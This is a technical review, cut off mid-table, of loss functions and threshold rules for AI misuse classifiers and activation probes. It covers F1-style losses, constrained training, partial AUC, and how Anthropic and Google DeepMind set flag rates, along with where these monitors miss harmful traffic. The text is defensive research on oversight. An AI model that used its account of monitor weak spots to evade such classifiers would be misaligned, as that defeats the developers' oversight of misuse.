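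$$\eta > \frac{\alpha T}{1 + (\alpha + \beta - 1)\,T}.$$

At $T = 0.6$, equal weights of 0.5 put this boundary at 0.3. Weights of 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss put it at 0.06. But choosing the weights doesn't fix the operating point, because $T$ is a result of training. If a better classifier reaches $T = 0.9$ with the second pair of weights, the boundary moves from 0.06 to 0.09.

#### Adjusting the prices during training

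In *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used a feedback rule to set the Tversky index's weights on false positives and false negatives. They fine-tuned models that watch a video and list which of six unsafe categories it belongs to. The index was the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers per video, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. This doesn't require a gradient of the reward, so the index can be computed from real counts instead of soft ones.

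The developer picks a target $r^*$ for the ratio of misses to false alarms. During training, the system keeps a moving average of both kinds of error and compares their ratio $r$ with the target:

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta_c\,(\ln r - \ln r^*), \qquad \alpha = 2\,(1-\sigma(u)), \qquad \beta = 2\,\sigma(u),$$

where $\eta_c$ is a small step size. Suppose the target is one miss for every two false alarms, but the model makes two misses for every false alarm. The difference of the logarithms is then $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. With the step size of 0.01 that Yang and colleagues used, a hundred such steps bring the prices from 1 and 1 to 0.4 for a false alarm and 1.6 for a miss. The prices stop moving once the model reaches the target.

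Yang and colleagues also trained models with fixed weights on false alarms and misses, but changing the weights had little effect. Recall was highest, at 77.5%, when a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, although that weighting should lower recall. With the feedback rule, recall fell steadily from 86.6% to 67.6% as the target ratio rose from 0.2 to 5. The models still missed their targets, with actual ratios of 0.31 and 1.75 at the two ends. The boundary's dependence on $T$ explains why fixed weights are imprecise, but not why they would have the opposite of the intended effect. They report no error bars, so some of this may be noise between training runs.

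The rule can also run separately for each category. Changing the targets from 1 for both categories to 5 for misinformation and 0.2 for extremism raised precision on misinformation from 55% to 70% and recall on extremism from 79% to 95%. Precision on extremism fell from 80% to 32%, which might be acceptable if people review the flags but not if the system deletes videos by itself.

### Class weights and focal loss

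Two common modifications of cross-entropy bring training closer to the deployment measure. Both still add up one term per exchange, so they avoid the difficulties of F1, but neither contains the measure itself.

Class weighting multiplies the loss of every harmful exchange by a constant $w$. For a group with a harmful share of $\eta$, the loss is then lowest at

$$p = \frac{w\eta}{w\eta + 1 - \eta}.$$

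With $w = 99$, a group that is 1% harmful gets a score of 0.5. If the classifier is flexible enough, weighting has the same effect as training without weights and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. If the classifier is too simple, the weights also change which errors it makes, because reducing the loss on harmful exchanges lowers the weighted total as long as the loss on benign exchanges rises by less than 99 times as much.

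Focal loss, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2017 for finding objects in images, weights each example by how badly the classifier does on it. With $q$ for the probability given to the correct label, it is

$$-(1-q)^{\gamma}\,\ln q,$$

and $\gamma$ is often 2. An easy benign exchange with a score of 0.01 keeps only one ten-thousandth of its cross-entropy, and a benign exchange with a score of 0.9 keeps 81%. This helps when thousands of easy examples drown out a few hard ones. Soft F1 also gives little weight to easy examples, but the two losses treat confident mistakes in opposite ways: focal loss keeps nearly all of their weight, and soft F1 removes it. Mislabelled exchanges are therefore more of a problem for focal loss. Its scores also aren't probabilities. With $\gamma = 2$, a group that is 90% harmful gets a score of about 0.69.

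### Learning the class weights from a constraint

A developer who wants at least 90% precision doesn't know which class weights will produce it. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to learn the weights during training.

#### Bounding the counts

They start with the hinge loss, which measures how far an exchange is from being on the correct side of the threshold $\tau$ by a margin of 1. In this method $\tau$ is on the logit scale, and the classifier learns it together with its other parameters. The hinge loss of a harmful exchange is $\max(0,\, 1 - (z - \tau))$, and that of a benign one is $\max(0,\, 1 + (z - \tau))$. Every wrong decision has a hinge loss of at least 1 and every correct one has at least 0, so the total hinge loss can't be smaller than the number of errors. With $L_+$ for the total over harmful exchanges and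 $L_-$ for the total over benign ones,

$$TP \ge n_+ - L_+, \qquad FP \le L_-.$$

Unlike the real counts, these bounds change smoothly enough for training, and each is a sum over exchanges.

#### Recall at a fixed precision

Precision is at least $\rho$ exactly when $(1-\rho)\,TP \ge \rho\,FP$. Replacing both counts with their bounds gives a stricter condition, so any classifier that meets it also has the required precision on the training data. Maximising the bound on recall means minimising $L_+$, and the problem becomes

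$$\min\; L_+ \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,L_- + L_+ \le n_+.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the constraint into a penalty. Collecting the terms gives

$$\min\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; (1+\lambda)\,L_+ \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,L_- \;-\; \lambda\, n_+,$$

where the minimum is over the classifier and its threshold. The last term doesn't depend on the classifier. For any given $\lambda$, what remains is a class-weighted loss with a weight of $1+\lambda$ for harmful exchanges and $\lambda\rho/(1-\rho)$ for benign ones.

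Training alternates between changing the classifier to reduce the weighted loss and adjusting $\lambda$, which goes up if the constraint is violated and down if there is slack. With a precision target of 90% and $\lambda = 0$, benign exchanges have no weight, so the classifier starts to flag everything. That violates the constraint, so $\lambda$ goes up. A benign exchange has about 0.8 times the weight of a harmful one at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4.5 times at $\lambda = 1$, and the ratio approaches 9 as $\lambda$ grows. Eban and colleagues point out that this justifies the common practice of reweighting examples to improve precision or recall. A developer could also find the right weight by trial and error, because it is only one number.

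#### Precision at a fixed recall

For a recall target of $r$, the highest precision comes from the fewest false alarms, and the same steps lead to

$$\min\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; L_- + \lambda\left(\frac{L_+}{n_+} - (1-r)\right).$$

Here benign exchanges keep a weight of 1, while the weight of harmful ones, $\lambda/n_+$, grows until the bound on recall reaches the target. Eban and colleagues show that F1 also reduces to a weighted classification problem. To optimize the area under the precision-recall curve, they use several precision targets at once, each with its own threshold and multiplier. They trained image classifiers with 5, 10 and 20 targets and got essentially the same results.

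The hinge bounds can be very loose. With 100 harmful exchanges and a recall target of 95%, $L_+$ may be at most 5. A single harmful exchange whose logit is 4 below the threshold uses up this allowance, even if the classifier catches the other 99 by a wide margin. Any further hinge loss on harmful exchanges then raises the multiplier, although actual recall is far above the target. Confident mistakes can therefore have too much influence on training here, whereas they have too little under soft F1.

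### Treating the threshold as part of the model

Later work dealt with the loose bounds by using smooth approximations to update the classifier but real counts to update the multiplier, as Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021) describe in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives*. Their own method removes the multiplier.

They use the fact that a developer can always meet a recall or FPR target by moving the threshold alone, as long as no two exchanges have the same score. Every setting of the classifier's parameters $\theta$ therefore comes with its own threshold $\tau(\theta)$. If $f$ is the measure to minimise, such as the miss rate, and the constraint is $g(\theta, \tau) = 0$, the implicit function theorem gives the change in the threshold when the parameters change:

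$$\nabla_\theta \tau = -\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, g}{\partial g/\partial \tau}.$$

The full gradient of the measure is then

$$\nabla_\theta f + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \tau}\,\nabla_\theta \tau.$$

The first term is the effect of changing the scores while the threshold is fixed. The second is the effect of moving the threshold so that the constraint still holds.

For a fixed FPR, one can work out what this means for each exchange. Kumar and colleagues replace each decision with a steep sigmoid centred on the threshold. Let $s_i$ be its slope at exchange $i$, which is large near the threshold and close to zero elsewhere. If the logit of a benign exchange rises by a small amount, the threshold rises by

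$$\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\ \text{benign}} s_j}$$

times that amount. Suppose one benign exchange accounts for 80% of the total slope. Raising its logit by 0.1 pushes the threshold up by 0.08, and every harmful exchange just above the threshold is now 0.08 closer to slipping through. Training therefore pushes down the benign exchanges that hold the threshold up, and pushes up the harmful exchanges near it. The two pushes add up to zero over the training set, so adding the same number to every logit achieves nothing. Exchanges far from the threshold, including hopeless ones, have almost no effect.

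After each training step, the method estimates the new threshold from the gradient. These estimates drift, so it periodically resets the threshold using real counts. In tests on photographs of faces, Kumar and colleagues did this once every 1,000 batches, with data from the next ten batches of 512. That works for an FPR of 1% or more. With a cap of 0.1%, even if all 5,120 examples were benign, only about five would be above the threshold, too few to place it accurately. On some small datasets, they also penalised classifiers whose error rates change abruptly with the threshold, hoping that the threshold would then work better on new data.

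### Training on the low-FPR part of the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random harmful exchange has a higher score than a random benign one. Most of that area lies at false positive rates that no developer would accept. The partial area includes only the part up to a maximum false positive rate, such as 1%. To increase it, training has to raise the scores of harmful exchanges above those of the highest-scoring 1% of benign exchanges.

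The simplest loss compares pairs. It takes each harmful exchange and each of those top-scoring benign exchanges, and penalises the pair if the harmful one isn't clearly ahead. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, use a smoother version to train detectors of AI-written text. With $\ell_{ij}$ for the penalty on harmful text $i$ and benign text $j$, and $n_-$ for the number of benign texts, the loss is

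$$\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\ \text{harmful}} \kappa\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j\ \text{benign}} e^{\ell_{ij}/\kappa}\right).$$

("Harmful" here means written by an AI.) This approach replaces the sharp cutoff with softmax weights, like the ones Cunningham and colleagues use for positions in an exchange. If four benign texts have penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last gets 95% of the weight at $\kappa = 1$ and 33% at $\kappa = 10$. A small $\kappa$ corresponds to a strict cap on the FPR, and a very large one gives the ordinary area. Thorat and Caines optimise the two-way partial area, which also leaves out the part of the curve where recall is too low to be useful. Their loss gives extra weight to the worst-ranked harmful texts as well as the worst-ranked benign ones.

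Kumar and colleagues use their thresholds to optimise the same measure. They take ten false positive rates across the range from zero to the cap and maximise the average recall at those rates.

### Where these losses go wrong

#### Batches without harmful examples

Training usually uses small batches. If 1% of the examples are harmful, a batch of 64 contains none with a probability of $0.99^{64}$, or 53%. Soft F1 is zero for such a batch whatever the scores are, so its gradient is also zero and over half of the batches contribute nothing to training. If one example in 10,000 is harmful, more than 99% of batches contribute nothing.

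Larger batches help. If 1% of examples are harmful, only 0.6% of 512-example batches contain none. Developers can also put a fixed number of harmful examples in every batch, or keep a buffer of earlier examples, although Eban and colleagues warn that a buffer may be impractical for models with very many labels. With an activation probe, the developer can avoid the problem by computing each gradient on the whole training set, as Kumar and colleagues did for their linear models.

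*Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media* (2024) uses a loss that averages two soft F1 scores, one for each class. In a batch without harmful examples, the score for the benign class still provides a gradient that reduces false alarms.

#### Biased estimates from batches

The average F1 of many batches isn't the F1 of the whole set, even when every batch contains something harmful, so training on the average optimises a different measure. Suppose 1% of examples are harmful and a classifier has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Its F1 on the whole set is 0.62. In random batches of 64, its average F1 is about 0.36 if batches without harmful examples count as zero, and about 0.76 if the developer leaves them out.

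Pooling the counts before dividing corrects this bias, and Yang and colleagues do this with their moving averages of misses and false alarms. Eban and colleagues' method mostly avoids the bias. For given multipliers, its loss for recall or precision targets is a weighted sum over exchanges, so a random batch gives the right gradient on average.

#### Flagging everything

A classifier that can't yet tell exchanges apart gives them all the same score $p$. With a harmful share of $\pi$, its soft F1 is

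$$\frac{2\pi p}{p + \pi},$$

which keeps rising as $p$ goes up. Early in training, soft F1 therefore pushes every score towards 1. In a training set that is half harmful, flagging everything achieves an F1 of 0.67, which could pass for a mediocre classifier. It is also hard to escape, because the gradient through the sigmoid is almost zero once all the scores are near 1.

Developers can avoid this by starting from a classifier trained with cross-entropy, which can already tell many harmful exchanges from benign ones. Averaging the F1 of both classes also helps. On balanced data, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 for the harmful class and 0 for the benign class, for an average of 0.33. A classifier that gives every exchange a score of 0.5 has a higher soft average of 0.5. A precision constraint also rules out flagging everything, but only if the target precision is above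 the harmful share of the training data.

#### Scores that are no longer probabilities

Soft F1 pushes each group's score to 0 or 1, depending on whether the fraction of the group that is harmful is below or above $F/2$. If $F$ is 0.5 and the classifier is flexible enough, a group that is 30% harmful and one that is 90% harmful both get a score of 1. The hinge loss has a similar effect. The partial-AUC losses depend only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the loss.

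Recalibration can repair a shifted scale but not tied scores, which is a serious drawback for a cascade that has to know which cases are uncertain. A mixed loss preserves more of this information. Trivedi, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Supervised-LLM Pipeline for Actionable Suggestion Mining in Unstructured Customer Reviews*, trained the first stage of a cascade this way. Their classifier selects reviews that contain a suggestion and passes them to a language model, so any suggestion it misses is lost. They combine cross-entropy with a second term:

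$$a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + (1-a)\,b\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{soft precision at threshold } t_k\right),$$

where the $K$ thresholds are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the terms. The aim is high recall with calibrated probabilities. The second term pulls against calibration, however, so the developer has to choose how much of it to accept. It also contains no recall, although Trivedi and colleagues call it recall-oriented. It can help recall only indirectly, because raising the score of a review with a suggestion improves soft precision.

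#### Dependence on the harmful share in training

Suppose a classifier reaches a soft F1 of 0.95 on a training set that is half harmful. Training then raises the score of every group that is more than 47.5% harmful in that set. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, correcting for the base rate turns 47.5% into about 0.009%, so the classifier learns to flag exchanges that are almost certainly harmless. A precision target has the same problem, because a classifier with 90% precision on balanced data may have 0.09% precision at the real base rate.

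Developers can weight the benign examples to imitate real traffic, but the weights are very large. With 10,000 examples of each class and a weight of 9,999 on each benign one, a classifier that catches all the misuse but wrongly flags a single benign example has an F1 of 0.67 instead of 1. One misuse example mislabeled as benign could have the same effect.

It is safer to choose an objective that doesn't depend on the base rate, such as recall at a capped FPR or the partial area under the ROC curve. Precision at a fixed recall also works, because the classifier with the fewest false alarms at that recall has the highest precision at every base rate. The ratio of misses to false alarms that Yang and colleagues control isn't safe in this way, because it shrinks as harmful exchanges become rarer.

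#### Retraining for a new target

A classifier trained for one operating point may rank examples poorly elsewhere on the curve, so a new target can require a new classifier and not just a new threshold. Yang and colleagues say that their targets guide training and can't adjust a finished model. The ratio a model achieves also depends on the traffic, so they recommend training several models with different targets and choosing between them on labelled data that resemble deployment. Each reinforcement learning run took about 20 hours on four GPUs.

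Training for a range of operating points reduces the need to retrain, and the methods of Eban and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both allow it. Retraining also takes less time when it starts from an existing model. Eban and colleagues tested their loss on a Google collection of over 300 million images, where training from scratch takes months, by training an existing model for several more days. Retraining a linear probe on stored activations takes little compute, but each new version still needs its own threshold and tests.

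## Do these losses give better thresholds than cross-entropy in practice?

A brief search found no study that trained the same misuse classifier with cross-entropy and with a metric-targeted loss, then tuned a threshold for each. The nearest evidence comes from work on AI-written text, video, customer reviews, images and hospital records. Metric-targeted losses mostly look better in that work, but the recent comparisons have gaps that could explain much of the difference.

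### What a fair comparison needs

A loss that beats cross-entropy at a threshold of 0.5 may only have moved the threshold. The earlier example had 10,520 exchanges in four groups, each scored with its true probability of harm. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the top group, and F1 is 0.37. A flexible classifier trained with soft F1 would raise the score of the group at 0.3 to 1, because 0.3 is above half the best F1, and its F1 at the same threshold would be 0.48. The first classifier also reaches 0.48 if the developer lowers its threshold to 0.25.

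Moving a threshold can change a real classifier's results even more. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two operating points for a guard based on BERT, a small language model, and trained with cross-entropy. At a threshold of 0.48, its recall is 86% and its precision 93%. At 0.13, recall is 100% and precision 63%. Someone who saw only these figures could easily credit the second set to a recall-oriented loss. (The reported accuracy implies that half the test prompts were harmful, so the false positive rate rose from 6% to 59%.)

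Class weights cause the same confusion. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes experiments that weighted sensitive documents 1.6 times as heavily as others. For a flexible classifier, that is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.38. However, the study trains both the baselines and the new model with and without the weights, so readers can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the loss.

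For a fair comparison, both losses also need the same data and the same amount of tuning. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast cancer screening, compares five training setups, including cross-entropy alone, with identical data splits and settings. But identical settings can still suit one loss better than another.

On a set of public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81. Logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, had reached about 0.95 in earlier work with the same language model. They attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes. If poor tuning can lower a linear probe's AUROC by more than ten points, a gain of two or three points from a new loss needs careful checking.

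Comparing losses also requires several training runs, because results depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. If F1 varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A researcher who tries ten settings of a new loss but trains the baseline once will therefore usually see an improvement, even if the new loss is no better. Researchers should give both losses the same number of runs and choose between runs using validation data rather than test data.

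Finally, the comparison should include data that differ from the training set, because classifiers trained with different losses can perform similarly on familiar data but very differently on new data.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Thorat and Caines trained five language models to recognise AI-written text, once with cross-entropy and once with a partial-AUC loss. On DACTYL, their own dataset, the choice of loss barely changed AUROC. All ten detectors scored above 99%, and the two versions of each model differed by less than 0.2 points.

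The differences were much larger on student essays from other collections. The table gives the two-way partial area, which considers only the region of the ROC plot where recall is above 40% and the false positive rate is below 30%. The score is the percentage of that region that lies under the ROC curve, so a perfect detector scores 100.

| Model (parameters) | DACTYL, cross-entropy | DACTYL, partial AUC | New essays, cross-entropy | New essays, partial AUC |
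|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4 million) | 92.0 | 91.8 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| TinyBERT (15 million) | 92.2 | 91.9 | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| distilRoBERTa (83 million) | 98.0 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 30.8 |
| ModernBERT (149 million) | 98.4 | 98.4 | 27.3 | 49.6 |
| DeBERTa (434 million) | 96.2 | 98.6 | 59.6 | 88.9 |

The partial-AUC loss did better on the new essays for four of the five models. If the two losses were equally good, that would happen by chance about 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The gains of 22 and 29 points for the two largest models are more convincing. On BEEMO, a collection of AI-written texts that people or other models had edited, the partial-AUC loss helped three models and hurt two. On two further collections, every detector scored below 8, whatever its loss.

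The detectors in each pair also differ in more than the loss. For the four smaller models, Thorat and Caines took the detector they had trained with cross-entropy, reset its classification head and trained it further with the partial-AUC loss. The partial-AUC versions therefore had more training, at half the learning rate. Their batches also held equal numbers of human and AI texts, whereas only about a fifth of the texts in the cross-entropy training data were AI-written.

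DeBERTa shows the largest gain, but its cross-entropy baseline is the least reliable. Thorat and Caines trained it from scratch with each loss, again with half the learning rate for partial AUC. During cross-entropy training, its validation score fell from 75 to 0 in the second pass through the data, so they stopped after the first. A cross-entropy run with the lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap. They don't report repeated runs, so it is also unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

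#### The test at fixed thresholds

Thorat and Caines then simulated a deployment. They set thresholds on DACTYL's student essays and applied them unchanged to the new essays, with these results:

| Target on DACTYL essays | ModernBERT, cross-entropy: FPR | Recall | DeBERTa, partial AUC: FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 5% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 15.6% | 94.6% |
| FPR of 1% | 92.9% | 90.1% | 3.0% | 89.0% |
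| Precision of 95% | 93.4% | 91.7% | 6.6% | 91.7% |
| Precision of 99% | 92.4% | 88.2% | 0.7% | 84.2% |

ModernBERT flagged more than nine in ten human essays as AI-written. At all four thresholds, it flagged a larger share of human essays than of AI essays, so flagging essays at random would have worked slightly better. DeBERTa was still useful, although its false positive rate was about three times the target in the first two rows.

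DeBERTa's precision at the strictest threshold was 99.4%, which seems to meet the target partly because 56% of the new essays were AI-written, compared with 27% of the essays used to set the threshold. At the original share, the same error rates would give a precision of about 98%.

The paper's headline result, an advantage of about 50 points in macro-F1 (the average F1 of the two classes), comes from this comparison. But the comparison changes the model as well as the loss. The selection rules also differed. Thorat and Caines picked ModernBERT for its performance on ordinary essays, and DeBERTa for its performance on essays by small language models that they had trained further on human writing.

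In the first table, ModernBERT with cross-entropy has a partial area of 27.3 on the new essays, DeBERTa with cross-entropy has 59.6, and DeBERTa with partial AUC has 88.9. Changing only the model therefore accounts for about half of the difference between the first and last results. The other half comes from the loss and everything that changed with it.

ModernBERT's ranking was also better than you would expect from its false positive rates. A partial area of 27.3 means that some threshold catches at least 56% of the AI essays with a false positive rate of 30%. The scores of human essays had shifted so far upward that none of the chosen thresholds was close to that one. With labelled essays from the new source, a school could have found a better threshold, but a detector that wrongly flags 30% of human essays would still be useless.

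### Unsafe videos and customer reviews

Yang and colleagues report that their adaptive Tversky method raised the Jaccard index on a video safety test from 40.7 to 75.4. This index divides the number of correctly chosen categories by the number that either the model or the annotators chose. The lower score comes from a general-purpose model with no training on this task, while the final model had ordinary supervised training on 11,036 labelled videos, followed by reinforcement learning. The gain therefore includes the benefit of training on labelled videos as well as any benefit from the Tversky method.

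They found that an all-or-nothing reward, which requires exactly the right set of categories, worked less well than rewards for partly correct answers. This helps in choosing a reward for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether the Tversky index works better than cross-entropy. A better test would compare the reinforcement-trained model with one that gets the same data and a similar amount of further supervised training.

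A fair baseline would also have its own thresholds. The model writes its categories as text, but a developer could read off the probability of each category and set a separate threshold for it. That takes almost no computing, whereas the adaptive method needs a new training run for each target. The extra training is justified only if it achieves higher recall at the same precision, because adjusting a threshold can already trade one for the other.

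The experiment by Trivedi and colleagues is closer to a controlled comparison. They trained the same classifier on 1,110 customer reviews with cross-entropy alone and with their hybrid loss. The hybrid loss raised recall from 88.7% to 92.2% with almost no change in precision. Lowering a threshold usually reduces precision, so this is some evidence that the ranking improved.

However, the four test sets contain only 202 reviews with a suggestion, so the improvement amounts to about seven reviews. A precision of around 90% means about 20 false alarms, and a few more or fewer would barely change it. Trivedi and colleagues report a bootstrap test with p < 0.01, but resampling test reviews doesn't capture the variation between training runs, and they list only one random seed. They also don't report tuning a threshold for either version. It would be easy to lower the cross-entropy classifier's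 threshold until it caught seven more suggestions and count the extra false alarms.

### Earlier results on images and hospital patients

On large image collections, Eban and colleagues reported substantial improvements over training for accuracy. Their results show that a constrained loss can work at scale, but image retrieval can tolerate more errors than misuse screening. A search system has to put good results near the top, and a few irrelevant pictures do little harm.

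Hospital alarms are a closer parallel to misuse screening, because false alarms use up staff time. Rath and Hughes (2022), in *Optimizing Early Warning Classifiers to Control False Alarms via a Minimum Precision Constraint*, trained classifiers to predict which patients would die. Their loss maximises recall while keeping precision above a chosen minimum. It replaces the loose hinge bounds of Eban and colleagues with tighter, sigmoid-shaped ones. On two large hospital datasets, classifiers trained with this loss met the precision target and had higher recall than the alternatives they tested.

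A precision target makes sense for a hospital whose future patients will resemble its past ones, because the death rate in the training data is then a reasonable guide to the future rate. It is less suited to misuse classifiers, because their training data rarely contains a realistic share of harmful examples.

### Why the effect can fade in large networks

As Eban and colleagues showed, a precision or recall constraint amounts to weighting the classes, with the weights adjusted during training. Such weights may have little lasting effect on a network that can fit all its training data. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that weights changed deep networks early in training but had less effect as training continued. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect.

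The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Let $m$ be an exchange's margin, meaning how far its logit is on the correct side of zero. For large margins, cross-entropy is approximately $e^{-m}$, and a class weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. If the classifier separates all the training examples, further training keeps increasing the margins, so subtracting 4.6 matters less and less.

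Suppose all benign training exchanges have a feature value of $x = 0$, all harmful ones have $x = 1$, and the classifier computes $z = k(x - t)$. Here $t$ is the boundary between the classes and $k$ grows during training. With equal numbers of both, the best boundary for a given $k$ is approximately

$$t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ln w}{2k}.$$

With a weight of 99, the boundary is at 0.27 when $k = 10$ and at 0.48 when $k = 100$; without a weight, it is at 0.5. A new exchange with $x = 0.4$ is flagged early in training but passes later, even though the weight hasn't changed.

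Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights lose their effect because the loss has an exponential tail, not because the network is large. If the loss instead falls like $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin, a weight of 99 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 99, and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow. In their experiments, a weighted loss of this type beat weighted cross-entropy by up to nine points of accuracy.

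Metric-targeted losses have a more basic problem with networks that can fit their training data perfectly. Once a classifier gets every training example right by a wide margin, its precision, recall and F1 on the training set are all 1. There are then no false positives or false negatives left to trade off, so any benefit from the loss has to come from earlier in training.

This suggests that small classifiers with a lot of data should benefit most, but in the DACTYL results the two largest models gained the most. Those models made only a few passes through more than 450,000 texts, though, so they may never have fitted the training set completely. Activation probes can also have this problem, because activations often consist of several thousand numbers, and a linear probe can separate almost any training set with fewer examples than that.

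### Training with cross-entropy and selecting by the deployment measure

A developer can also use the deployment measure without training on it. Kramár and colleagues trained all their probes with cross-entropy, then used a weighted average of error rates to choose between them:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Each $e_i$ is the error rate on one dataset. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. For each probe, they picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They did this for 100 seeds per architecture and kept the best seed.

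Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, a missed attack can count for more than a false alarm even when the false positive rate has the heavier weight. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate makes one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

Choosing the best seed instead of the median one lowered the weighted error on the test data by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction was 0.003. Two unstable architectures account for most of the average. For a linear probe with a moving average, choosing the best seed raised the error slightly, from 0.084 to 0.086.

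Choosing the best seed for each architecture in hindsight would have lowered the error by about 0.021 on average, so choosing seeds on the validation data achieved only about a third of the possible gain. Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of prompts for validation and testing, which partly explains the shortfall. The validation set also contained only 483 short attacks, so small differences between seeds could easily be noise.

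Architecture mattered more than the loss. The median seed of the simple linear probe had a test error of 0.064, compared with 0.025 for the best architecture (0.027 in the paper's detailed table). Some of this gain may come from the training settings that held back linear probes on the public tasks, but better settings wouldn't easily fix the linear probe's failure on very long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues used the same measure, weighted validation error, to guide a much larger search. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best-scoring versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The final design had a test error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the 2.64% of the researchers' own best-supported design. Test error improved less than the validation scores had suggested, and the researchers believe that a large early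 gain came partly from lucky random seeds. Selecting by the deployment measure can therefore overfit too, especially with thousands of candidates.

Selection still has practical advantages. In the earlier example with 10 harmful and 1,000 benign exchanges, model A had lower cross-entropy, but a developer who compared recall at an FPR of 1% would choose model B. If the target later changes, the developer can choose again from the stored candidates without retraining. But selection can only find a good classifier if cross-entropy training happens to produce one. Kramár and colleagues kept the training loss fixed, so they didn't test whether a metric-targeted loss would produce better candidates.

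Thorat and Caines used a mild version of this approach for their baselines. They kept the epoch with the best partial area on validation data, even when the training loss was cross-entropy. Choosing the epoch this way makes their comparison a little fairer, but it didn't prevent ModernBERT from failing on new essays, because the validation data came from the same dataset as the training data.

### How far the results carry over to misuse

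The essay results are probably the most relevant, because they involve fine-tuned language models, low false positive rates and a change in the type of text between training and testing. Misuse classifiers face a similar change when they are trained on synthetic conversations and then screen real ones. If the DACTYL pattern holds for misuse classifiers, the losses would perform equally well on synthetic test data, and the benefit would appear only on real traffic.

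But the strictest false positive rate targeted in the essay test was 1%, and Anthropic has set thresholds to give a rate of about 0.1%. A partial-AUC loss aimed at 0.1% would focus on a tenth as many benign examples, which makes overfitting more likely. Essays also lack the hard negatives that make misuse screening difficult.

The hospital results are most relevant to small probes trained on plenty of representative data, which few developers have for serious misuse. The video results concern a model that writes its verdict, so they provide little evidence about classifiers that already produce a score developers can threshold.

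Better training data can also bring large gains for guard models. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) fine-tuned a guard on harmful and harmless requests with wording that ranged from indirect to blunt. This raised the guard's recall from 24% to 89% on harmful requests that the protected model would answer.

The missing comparison would take little compute for activation probes. A developer who has stored the activations could train 100 probes with each loss, tune every threshold on the same validation data and compare recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% on real traffic. Labelling enough of that traffic to measure the difference would take the most effort.

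## How do developers set the threshold, and how long does it hold?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a rule for choosing a threshold. Anthropic fixes how often a classifier may flag ordinary conversations and accepts the resulting recall. Google DeepMind gives each type of error a weight and picks the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Both rules use error rates measured on a sample of past conversations, so the threshold works only while future traffic resembles that sample.

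### Anthropic's fixed flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues generally set their thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. In effect, they sort the conversations by score and put the threshold just below the top one in a thousand. This requires no harmful examples or labels, although a few of the flagged conversations may be real misuse. It also fixes the refusal rate in advance, so a better classifier improves recall, the share of misuse it catches, rather than refusing fewer conversations. But the rule doesn't measure recall, so Anthropic has to pay people to attack the system to find out how much misuse gets through.

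WildChat only roughly matched Anthropic's own traffic. Both systems had a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but in production the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The two systems were used with different Claude models, which may explain part of the difference. Production traffic contained fewer conversations that triggered the classifiers than WildChat did, but a product popular with biology students could easily have exceeded the 0.1% target.

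### Google DeepMind's weighted errors

Kramár and colleagues use their weighted error to set the threshold as well as to choose between probes. The weight of 2 for hard negatives has no influence on the threshold, because their validation data contain none. It matters only when they compare finished classifiers on the test data. The threshold therefore minimises

$$50 \cdot \text{FPR} + 5 \cdot \text{miss rate}.$$

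Google DeepMind's rule is to lower the threshold as long as each extra point of FPR adds at least ten points of recall. This sets the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve is 10, whereas Anthropic's rule sets it at a fixed FPR. Under Google DeepMind's rule, a better classifier can therefore have a higher or lower FPR than its predecessor.

Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 because the probes let too many attacks through. The change had these effects on their rolling-means probe:

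| | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
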